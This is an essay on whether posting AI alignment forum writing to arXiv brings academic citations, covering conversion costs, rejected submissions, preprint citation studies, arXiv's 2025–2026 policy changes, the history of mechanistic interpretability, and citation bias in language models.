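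One reader thought arXiv would add only status, because a search for an AI safety topic already turns up the forums first and a PDF is harder to browse than a web page. The forums may come first in an ordinary web search, but the indexes that academics use often don't include forum posts. Another reader said that some authors avoid publicity for fear that spreading their ideas would speed up AI development.

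Most of the disagreement was about the work required. According to the post, a submission could take less than an hour if all went well. David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, said it usually took him under 15 minutes, but his papers were already written in LaTeX, the typesetting system that arXiv prefers. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought that, as a rule of thumb, a blog post that took less than 300 hours of work probably should not go on arXiv. He also warned that moderators would object to automatically converted posts, and advised authors to follow the format of a major conference.

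### What conversion costs and what it brings

David Manheim, who had helped turn three pieces of forum work into arXiv papers, gave rough figures for each. The most successful was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper extended a forum post in which Garrabrant had divided the ways this happens into four kinds.

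The simplest kind, called regressional, can occur without any cheating. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that is the sum of an applicant's true ability and random luck, each averaging zero. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of only 2, because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without affecting the thing it measures, as when a child takes up basketball to grow tall. In the adversarial kind, other agents exploit the measure for their own ends.

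Manheim estimated that the original post took well under 300 hours of direct work, though he and Garrabrant had thought about the subject for much longer. The comments and discussion around it took around 50 hours. The paper took about 100 more, shared among the two authors and the people who helped with editing, for LaTeX, diagrams, polishing, and new material where Manheim disagreed with the post. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022. Manheim did not name the index he used, but it was probably Google Scholar, since he said Google had found no citations yet for his two newer papers.

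One of those newer papers came from a post by Issa Rice on the different reasons people give for thinking that agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and act well, will make AI safer. Rice reported spending less than 20 hours on the post, because most of the reading belonged to a larger project, and 89 hours on turning it into a paper. Manheim added 20 to 60 hours of his own, so the conversion took at least five times as long as the post. Before Rice gave these figures, Manheim had guessed up to 50 hours for the post and perhaps another 100 for the paper.

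Much of that time improved the paper, which needed more text, better figures and proper citations. Rewriting it in a scholarly style, adjusting margins and drawing diagrams in LaTeX did not improve it.

The third paper was the cheapest to convert relative to its size. It compiled a forum sequence from a project on modelling the risks of advanced AI, and that project had taken at least 1,000 hours and probably closer to 3,000. Turning the sequence into a report cost a couple of thousand dollars for a few dozen hours of editing. arXiv accepted the report even though the team did not use LaTeX and the diagrams were screenshots.

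The other two papers were much newer than the Goodhart paper, so their lack of citations in 2022 is weak evidence about their eventual influence. The Goodhart paper's 57 citations are a respectable total for conceptual work, but arXiv alone can't explain them, since the paper took about 100 hours of work beyond the post.

### Posts that arXiv refused

In August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out how it did this.

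The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. A clock shows the same idea with 12 in place of 113. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2, and 9 + 5 does leave 2 after division by 12. The network gets the effect of adding angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, as in the school formula:

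cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. On the clock, the answer 2 would score cos 0° = 1, 3 would score cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, would score −1. The real network combines several circles with different step sizes, which separates the right answer more clearly from its neighbours.

Nanda printed the post to PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it. Hendrycks blamed the formatting and said that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, seemed to think well of the content. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. Nanda concluded that posting to arXiv was harder than the original post had suggested, though it might still be worth the effort.

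A few months later the work was on arXiv as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. This version had three more authors and new measurements showing that the circle method formed gradually, well before the network's answers suddenly improved. It was stronger than the version arXiv had refused, but that earlier version already had the central finding, which ICLR's peer reviewers accepted.

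Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI could be made safe, hired someone to turn his book-length series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without explanation. He guessed that the problem was the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, the unusual mix of subjects, or some combination of these. He put the PDF on OSF, a free repository for research, instead.

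Other people had no trouble posting to arXiv. One commenter formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX output, and arXiv accepted it. Manheim had posted several papers while unaffiliated. He said arXiv had also accepted his paper on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he now considers badly researched and thinks should not be there. Another commenter claimed that the moderators were hostile to independent researchers without a PhD, but Manheim's experience doesn't support this.

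These reports come from people who chose to comment, so they can't be used to estimate a rejection rate. But they show that acceptance doesn't reliably indicate quality, because the moderators check whether a submission looks like a contribution to a scientific field, and a casual layout can count against it.

### From post to paper in three months

The activation-addition work moved to arXiv much more easily. In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues published *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* on the forums. Within about a day, a commenter linked to the 2022 argument for posting on arXiv. By August the team had posted a paper, *Activation Addition*, with the same central method.

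The method changes what a language model writes without retraining it. The researchers run the model on two contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record its hidden state at one layer each time. They subtract one state from the other, multiply the difference by a chosen strength s, and add the result to the hidden state while the model reads an ordinary prompt:

h′ = h + s · (h(Love) − h(Hate))

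For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), the state for "Love" is (0, 3) and the state for "Hate" is (2, 1). Subtracting the "Hate" state from the "Love" state gives (−2, 2). With a strength of 0.5, the method adds (−1, 1), and the new state is (0, 3). The later layers continue from there, and the text tends to move towards the first word's meaning. In one of the team's examples, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it described the person as beautiful.

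Later work on steering commonly cites the paper. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, co-written by Turner and posted to arXiv that December, extended the method by averaging the difference in activations over many pairs of prompts.

The logit lens, another simple method for GPT-2 that began as a forum post, became a standard citation without an arXiv paper, while the earlier arXiv paper by Kao and colleagues did not, so in that case arXiv was neither necessary nor enough. An arXiv version may still have helped the activation-addition team, because several groups were working on similar methods in 2023, and a paper with a date, an abstract and a related-work section makes it easier for competitors to see what to cite.

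### Do preprints get more citations?

Studies of preprints find that papers on arXiv collect more citations than others, but they disagree with the 2022 post about why. The best-known figure for computer science comes from *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018), by Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar. Among papers accepted at leading computer science conferences, those posted to arXiv before the acceptance notice received on average 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards. The comparison controlled for the conference, the authors' previous citation records and time on arXiv. The researchers said the result is not causal.

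Every paper in that comparison ended up on arXiv and passed peer review, so the 65% measures the value of posting early and isn't direct evidence about forum posts that never become papers.

The larger difficulty is that authors choose what to put on arXiv, and they probably choose their better work. Suppose a forum has 100 research posts. Twenty are excellent and would get 10 citations each wherever they appeared, and the other 80 would get 1 each. If only the excellent posts go on arXiv, the arXiv group will average 10 citations and the rest will average 1. Someone comparing the two groups would find a tenfold advantage even though arXiv had no effect. The work of converting a post makes this selection more likely, since few people will spend 100 hours on a post they think is weak.

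Research on other sciences suggests that much of the citation gap arises because authors post their better papers on arXiv. Philip Davis and Michael Fromerth (2007) examined 2,765 articles from four mathematics journals and found that those on arXiv had 35% more citations, or about 1.1 more per article. They found some evidence that authors post their more citable articles, but none that earlier availability explained the gap. Henk Moed (2007) studied condensed matter physics and found both a strong bias towards better papers and a benefit from being available sooner. After correcting for both effects in six journals, he found no general advantage from free access.

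*Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Yanai Elazar and colleagues, 2023) uses ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 to test whether posting a paper before review helped it get accepted, while trying to remove the influence of quality. The method needs an outcome that quality affects but early posting does not, and the paper uses later citations. If early-posted papers have more citations, the method attributes the difference to quality and corrects the acceptance estimate for it. After this correction, early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and the effect did not differ significantly between well-known and less-known authors.

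The assumption behind that correction contradicts the main argument of the 2022 post. If early posting does bring extra citations, the method attributes some of that gain to quality and underestimates the effect on acceptance. The assumption is more reasonable for ICLR submissions, most of which reach readers through the conference anyway, than for a forum post that academic indexes would not otherwise include.

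The strongest evidence that visibility itself matters comes from arXiv's daily announcements, which list new papers in order of submission. Some authors submit right after the deadline to get first place in the next list. In *Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv* (2009), Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, compared papers by their position in these lists. Astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. For first-place papers that seemed to be there by accident, it was 44% higher. Some of the gap therefore came from authors promoting work they believed in, but prominence on the list also brought citations years later.

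The accidental papers were already on arXiv, so their advantage is over other arXiv papers. A post newly added to arXiv might gain more or less. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would need willing authors to let chance decide which of their posts to convert to arXiv papers. On the evidence so far, an arXiv version probably increases citations to a good research post, but by much less than a simple comparison between posts and papers would suggest.

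### Which posts could go on arXiv now?

arXiv has become harder to enter since 2022. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, must first pass peer review at a journal or conference. Review at a workshop is generally not enough. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and language models had made them easy to produce.

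The requirement enforced an old rule more strictly. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that arXiv had never officially accepted these two types of paper, but that moderators had let some in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are unaffected.

arXiv's general rules exclude more. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it usually refuses. It does accept books and lecture notes, but they need new results or, for books, a current review of interest to professional researchers.

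Together these rules exclude much alignment writing. An essay arguing that AI systems are likely to seek power is a position paper. Joe Carlsmith's long report on that question reached arXiv more than a year after its first release, but a similar report would now probably need acceptance by a journal or conference first. Research agendas resemble proposals for future research, and a survey like Lilian Weng's on reward hacking is a review article. A curated list such as Krakovna's would be an awkward submission at any time, and more so given the complaint, quoted by 404 Media, that many reviews are "little more than annotated bibliographies".

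The new practice is much less likely to exclude writing that reports experiments or new methods. It would not exclude the grokking analysis, the activation-addition paper or the logit lens, which all report results, though a moderator could still object to their form. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had no experiments, but it introduced definitions and a model of its own, so a moderator could reasonably call it either research or a position paper.

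Writers of position papers can also submit to the tracks that ICML and NeurIPS now have for them, then post on arXiv if accepted. This takes months longer than posting first and seeking reviewers later, as authors used to do. Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors an immediate DOI for the kinds of preprint arXiv now turns away. Someone without a university can use OSF, as Byrnes did, although few machine learning researchers look there for new work.

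arXiv has also tightened its rules on who may submit. First-time submitters used to need only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026 they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, submitters may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

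An endorser must either know the author or see the paper, but does not have to check that the paper is correct. Endorsement is therefore a small obstacle for a forum writer who knows people in the field, and the 2022 post included an offer to endorse people or help them find endorsers. Endorsement is a larger obstacle for a pseudonymous writer like nostalgebraist.

Submitters also risk more if they are careless with AI tools. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that after the ban, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. According to CERN Courier (2026), the standard is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", which should spare careful writers who use AI to reformat a post. AI tools have probably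 made conversion much faster than Rice's 89 hours, at least for the typesetting.

AI tools have also increased everyone else's submissions. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October it therefore temporarily limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter and not to every author, so large teams can take turns submitting.

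Few individual forum writers would ever reach that limit. In 2022, several commenters liked the idea of a central service that would pick out suitable posts, convert them and submit them for their authors. The limit is more of a problem for such a service, because one person running it could now submit at most 24 papers a year. arXiv also tells endorsers to vouch only for people who are submitting their own work.

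## Who does the citing?

A forum post that reaches arXiv is easier for people outside the forums to find, but they may not be the ones citing it. Many alignment researchers now publish at machine learning conferences, and they could be citing posts they had already read on the forums. In that case, a post's citation count would mostly reflect how many of its early readers went on to publish in machine learning.

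If this explanation is right, alignment researchers wrote most of the citing papers, and citations became common only after those researchers started publishing at conferences. Mechanistic interpretability is a good test case because two researchers have written a history of how its forum community met the academic one.

### Two communities study the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two groups that studied the insides of language models with little contact between them. The older group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Since 2016, its members had been publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, gave their subject its own track.

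The newer group grew out of the Circuits thread. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his team's work on image networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The team's approach was new in image research, but when he and others applied it to language models from 2021, NLP researchers were already using similar methods. Many who joined them had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often joined because they thought AI could threaten human survival and that understanding it would help.

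Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Members of the alignment community disagreed about whether to publish in academic venues. Many NLP researchers didn't know the group existed.

When the newcomers did start publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, called a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others important, but said it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". (Probing means training a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states.)

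The complaints suggest that the newcomers cited what they already knew. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the language model reading lists in popular guides to the field often start with papers from 2021 or 2022. In one of these guides, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Authors from outside the alignment forums also overlook earlier work. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, cite nostalgebraist's post for the logit lens rather than the earlier paper on BERT by Kao and colleagues. People in any field tend to cite the version they learned from, so citing a forum post over an earlier paper doesn't by itself show that an author came from the forums.

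### Why the academics took up the label

Many NLP researchers later began to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this partly by incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A Cornell Tech professor observed that people who had not yet started a PhD were the most excited about it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. The newcomers' energy was another reason, and NLP researchers used the label to show that they were part of the same conversation.

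The evidence for these motives is anecdotal, and nobody counted how many researchers changed their vocabulary or asked them why. Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to the NLP side. They cite their own studies among the work that predates the newcomers', and most of the complaints they quote come from their colleagues. But they discussed the history with Olah and Nanda and credit the newcomers with making the field popular. Their account is probably reliable about where people published, but less so about how much earlier work the newcomers failed to read.

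Incentives like these make citations from outside the alignment community harder to interpret. An NLP researcher who adopts the label to attract students may cite the newcomers' best-known work for the same reason, and that citation would still depend on the alignment community's popularity.

Other academics have since repeated this history with a change. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from a Polish university, cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the story of the two communities but write that both pursued the same goal, AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe had associated the concern about catastrophic risk with the newcomers, and thought both groups were motivated by curiosity, social responsibility and a wish to improve their tools.

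Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also note that research databases don't list the field's blog and forum work. When they searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications from 2024. They write that most of the early research appeared on blogs and forums, and give LessWrong as an example without naming a post there. An academic can therefore acknowledge the forum literature without adding to any post's citation count.

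### What the maps of the literature count

The four studies below map parts of this literature, but none counts citations of forum posts.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, sorts 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers into five clusters by the similarity of their text. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. But the study counts texts, so it can't show whether the arXiv papers cite the posts.

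Two recent studies measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller selected these from more than 100,000 papers, first by keyword and then with a language model. They studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisier sign of engagement, and they left out arXiv preprints.

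Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The rate was lower for each field separately, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the fields lowers both fields' rates but is counted only once in the total. These rates imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields.

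The figures agree this closely only if every author belongs to just one of the two fields, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had papers that matched keywords from both. The calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one field, so the 83.1% figure probably overstates how sharp the divide is.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, first posted March 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. No conference is devoted only to AI safety, and much of the newest safety work appears as preprints or blog posts. The safety sample therefore combines an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with others, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

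A language model gave each ethics and safety paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales went into a category called disengagement. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the circuits inside a language model may leave out fairness because fairness has nothing to do with its experiment. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the scoring model's, and agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

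They list mesa-optimization among the concerns that appear almost only in the safety papers, so the term seems hardly to have reached AI ethics.

Both studies compare safety with ethics, and neither directly tests whether the people who cite forum posts came from the alignment community. Many of the safety papers cover adversarial attacks and robustness, and are by researchers who may never have read the Alignment Forum. Even a complete split between the two fields would not show whether machine learning researchers outside them cite forum posts.

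Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, come closer to answering the question. They took every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two major NLP conferences, and added the works those papers cite and the works that cite them, for a total of 185,384 papers. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. A classifier assigned most of the subjects from titles and abstracts. It was often wrong, though it was better at recognising interpretability papers.

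They also surveyed 138 people in the NLP community, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability work gave them research ideas. The respondents were volunteers, and many were PhD students, but both methods indicate that people outside the subfield read and cite this work.

The result does not extend to forum posts, because Mosbach and colleagues left out work published on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's site and said that future research should study its impact. Their starting set also leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the general machine learning conferences that the forum community prefers to NLP ones. Informal work therefore appears in their results mainly when people chose to mention it. Some survey respondents named blog posts that had influenced them, and Mosbach and colleagues mention Anthropic's "residual stream" as an influential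 metaphor.

### Inside and outside, paper by paper

Without a count, the only evidence is individual citing papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by how its lead authors entered the field, so they count a conference paper as the alignment community's work if its lead authors came through that community. The table uses a looser version of this rule for papers that cite the logit lens post, the mesa-optimization paper or Krakovna's essay on specification gaming.

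| Work cited | Citing papers from inside the alignment community | Citing papers from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The logit lens post | Belrose and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald; Saphra and Wiegreffe |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | *Researching Alignment Research* | Two papers by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues |
| The specification gaming essay | Skalse and colleagues; Dharna and colleagues | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (probably) |

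Skalse and Krakovna are alignment researchers, and because Krakovna co-wrote the paper by Dharna and colleagues, that citation is partly a self-citation. Belrose's team had been in touch with nostalgebraist. Von Oswald's group left the safety questions aside. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the hardest to place, because a general introduction to a field gives little evidence of how its authors learned of the essay.

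The table has only nine papers, which weren't chosen at random, so it can't show what share of citations comes from outsiders. It does show that outsiders have cited the logit lens post and the mesa-optimization paper, so the rival explanation can't account for all the citations of either. For specification gaming, the table has only one uncertain case of a citation by outsiders.

The timing also counts against the strongest version of the explanation. Von Oswald's first paper appeared in 2022, when most mechanistic interpretability was still on forums and chat servers. Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University, and her colleagues were also applying the logit lens calculation to model weights before the newcomers arrived at conferences in large numbers. (Whether they credited the post is a separate question.)

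Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the method to both nostalgebraist's post and academic papers by Geva's group and another team. Their bibliography also lists at least eight tweets and labels several of Anthropic's reports as blog posts. They thank anonymous reviewers, who evidently did not insist on removing these entries. An outsider writing about the community itself has more reason than most to cite informal sources, but the example shows that reviewers sometimes allow them.

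Some citing authors are hard to classify. Roytburg and Miller cite a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings*, for the distinction between outer and inner alignment, instead of the earlier arXiv paper by Hubinger and colleagues that introduced those terms. They list the post's author as "Alignment Forum", so the person who wrote it gets no credit. A citation index would probably miss the reference.

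Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh may have had a similar problem citing causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network's behaviour that the non-profit Redwood Research published on the Alignment Forum in 2022. Their label for it is just "22", whereas their other labels begin with letters from an author's name, so the entry seems to have no author.

Citations seem to be concentrated on a few posts, and Alignment Forum members moving into academia would also not explain why people cite those posts in particular. Members could have cited any post on the forum in their conference papers, so if familiarity were enough, citations would be spread over many. Even insiders must have had some other reason to choose those few.

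Insiders' most plausible role is to introduce informal work to outside researchers. A researcher who knew the logit lens from LessWrong could cite it in an academic paper, as Belrose's team did, and a linguist could then learn of it without visiting the forum. But none of the outside authors in the table says how they found the work they cite.

### When a language model suggests the reference

Researchers now also ask language models what to cite. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested a model's answers from memory, without web search. They used 166 papers from four leading AI conferences, with 3,066 references in total. The papers had all appeared online after GPT-4's training data cut-off.

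For each paper, the researchers gave GPT-4 the author names, conference, abstract and introduction, with anonymous markers in place of the citations. They asked it to suggest a work for each marker, then searched Semantic Scholar for the suggestions by title and author. They ran the whole procedure five times.

About 64% of the suggestions matched a record in Semantic Scholar. Around 17% were works the paper cited somewhere, and about 7% were the work cited at that exact place. Most of the suggestions that existed were still relevant, in that they had citation links to the paper's real references or to other suggestions.

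The real works that GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the human authors had chosen. The gap remained when the researchers compared works of similar age, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern, though their training data may have included the papers. GPT-4 also tended to invent a reference where the human authors had cited a little-known work.

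Algaba and colleagues suggest that models learn the most-cited titles best because they see them most often in training. If so, models would favor informal writing that is already well cited. Suppose ten forum posts make the same point, one with 50 citations and nine with 5 each. If people cite the posts in proportion to their existing citations, the most-cited post gets 50 of every 95 new citations, or 53%. If a model instead cites them in proportion to the square of their citation counts, that post gets 2,500 of every 2,725, or 92%. The square is only an illustration, since the study did not estimate a formula.

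A model's help would therefore probably bring the logit lens post more citations and make it harder for a new post to get its first. Forum posts may be a partial exception, because a model can learn about a post from the forum itself, where many later posts link to nostalgebraist's. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The study can't test it either, because it counts a suggestion as real only if Semantic Scholar has a record of it. If GPT-4 had correctly suggested a forum post that the database lacked, the researchers would have classed it as non-existent. In a variant of the experiment, they asked GPT-4 to replace the suggestions they had classed this way. The share that matched a record rose to 86%, but the replaced suggestions could have included real forum posts.

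Current assistants can search while they write, so they depend less on memory than the models in this study, but a search limited to academic databases would still miss most posts. arXiv penalizes invented references, so authors have a reason to check the ones an assistant suggests. Those who check against an academic database may make the same mistake as the experiment, and a hurried author could delete a genuine forum post because the database has no record of it.

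## Do concrete examples, usable methods and curated lists make the difference?

The few informal works that receive most of the citations each gave other papers something to use. Krakovna's list supplied examples, the logit lens post described a procedure, and the mesa-optimization paper introduced a term. But looking only at highly cited works can't show that this is why people cite them, because uncited posts may have offered the same things.

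Studying only the often-cited posts can't show whether new terms explain their success. Suppose a forum publishes 1,000 posts in a year, machine learning papers often cite 10 of them, and all 10 introduced a new term. If 300 of the other 990 posts also introduced one, then only 10 of the 310 posts with a new term, or about 3%, were often cited. If all 990 did, new terms would not explain why those 10 were cited more than the rest.

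A proper test would count the citations to each post in a random sample, but nobody seems to have done this. A weaker test compares the successes with posts that forum members valued highly and with a few papers that had little success.

### The posts that the forum links to most

LessWrong records links between its pages, which it calls pingbacks. A member of the site's team ranked posts from 2022 by pingbacks in *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, hoping to find neglected posts that later writers had relied on. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first with 159 links from posts and comments. "Simulators" was second with 128, "Reward is not the optimization target" was sixth with 63, and Nanda and Lieberum's grokking analysis was seventh with 49.

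These totals include authors' links to their own work, which matter a lot for some posts. All 28 links to "Notes on Resolve" came from its own author. Self-links matter less for the four posts above. Without them, "AGI Ruin" keeps 157 links, "Simulators" 123, "Reward is not the optimization target" 46 and the grokking analysis 42. One commenter suggested a version of PageRank, Google's method of giving a link more weight when many other pages link to the page it comes from. That would improve the ranking but would still measure only what forum members use.

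Academic papers seem to cite different posts from the ones forum users link to most. "AGI Ruin" had collected over twice as many forum links as the logit lens post, in much less time, but there is little sign that it is a standard reference in machine learning.

Nobody seems to have published dated citation counts for the four 2022 posts, which would settle how large the gap is. Citation indexes also handle forum posts so badly that a low count wouldn't mean much. The available evidence is what each post contains that a citing author could use, and a handful of papers that did use it.

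### A claim, a frame, a distinction and a result

"AGI Ruin" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that the first AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone. He argues that researchers usually find good methods late. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions, before researchers discovered that the simpler ReLU worked better. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers will have to succeed on their first critical attempt with the equivalent of sigmoids. He would expect people to solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries.

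Researchers can use Krakovna's and Yudkowsky's lists for very different purposes. A row in Krakovna's list is evidence that something happened, while an item in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" is a conclusion that an author who relies on it has to defend or present as one person's opinion. A paper could cite "AGI Ruin" as motivation or background, to show that some people are very worried.

"Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, offers a way of thinking about language models. Janus argued in September 2022 that models like GPT are simulators, which can produce text as many different characters, called simulacra, would write it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, alignment writers of the 2010s had mostly imagined three other kinds of AI: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers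 questions.

Academic papers use the terms "simulator" and "simulacrum". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines the simulator as the language model together with the program that picks each next token and an interface for the user. A simulacrum is a character the simulator plays, and it exists only while that system runs. The distinction helps explain why users can talk a chatbot into making threats. On this view, the threats show that a model trained on every kind of human behaviour can play unpleasant people. They don't reveal the model's true character, because it has none.

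*Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on when one system counts as a simulation of another, credits the post directly. Its author lists the usefulness of viewing language models as simulators among several background assumptions and adds, "I first encountered the idea in janus (2022)." The paper would lose little without this credit, since the author doesn't argue for the assumption and goes on to use a separate theory of causal models.

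In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes a claim about reinforcement learning, and the details of the algorithm matter for it. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, an agent has a number for each action, its preference, and softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. After the agent acts, training changes the preferences by:

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a)

R is the reward, α is the step size, and the last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Suppose there are two actions with preferences of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. The agent takes the first and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, that action's preference rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5, which raises the first action's probability to about 0.73. With a reward of 0, the preferences and probabilities would have stayed the same.

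The reward appears only in the update, and the agent never needs to receive it as an input. Turner argues that this kind of training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, and that the agent doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task (eating pizza, in his example) to the completed task without reward. Unlike the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, this definition doesn't require an explicit objective or an internal search. It concerns only the agent's choices, so an experimenter could test for it without looking inside the network.

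In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes REINFORCE and the newer PPO. The restriction is important because an agent that predicts the reward of several plans and picks the best does use reward as a target. Someone who follows a 2022 citation today finds a narrower claim than the title suggests.

Turner cited the post in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he co-wrote. The reference list gives the post's Alignment Forum address and an arXiv address for the mesa-optimization paper. A third entry credits Joe Carlsmith with his report on power-seeking AI but links to a forum post of comments on it, so even authors who know the forum well can send readers to the wrong text.

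*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) links to a Colab notebook that lets readers check its result, as nostalgebraist's logit lens post had done. The forum later included the post in its "Best of LessWrong 2022" collection. Academic authors now have little reason to cite it, because they can cite *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead. That paper's arXiv page lists three dated versions, so authors can specify which one they mean.

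People who knew both versions soon treated the paper as the main one. It reached arXiv on 12 January 2023, and on 4 February AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviews alignment researchers, introduced Nanda's work under the paper's title. The host, Daniel Filan, also called two reports from Anthropic's website "papers". Nanda was doing independent research when they recorded the episode, so the grokking work did not depend on a laboratory.

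### Thirteen cases side by side

The table compares these four posts with the successes from earlier sections and with two arXiv papers that had little success as references. One is Kao and colleagues' paper on BERT, and the other is a paper that Rice and Manheim adapted from a forum post on agent foundations.

Here "known institution" means the work carried the name of a well-known laboratory or institute, and "concrete" means it reports real cases or an experiment. A "reusable object" is something another researcher can copy into their own work, such as a procedure, a definition or a set of cases. All the entries are judgements, and some are close calls.

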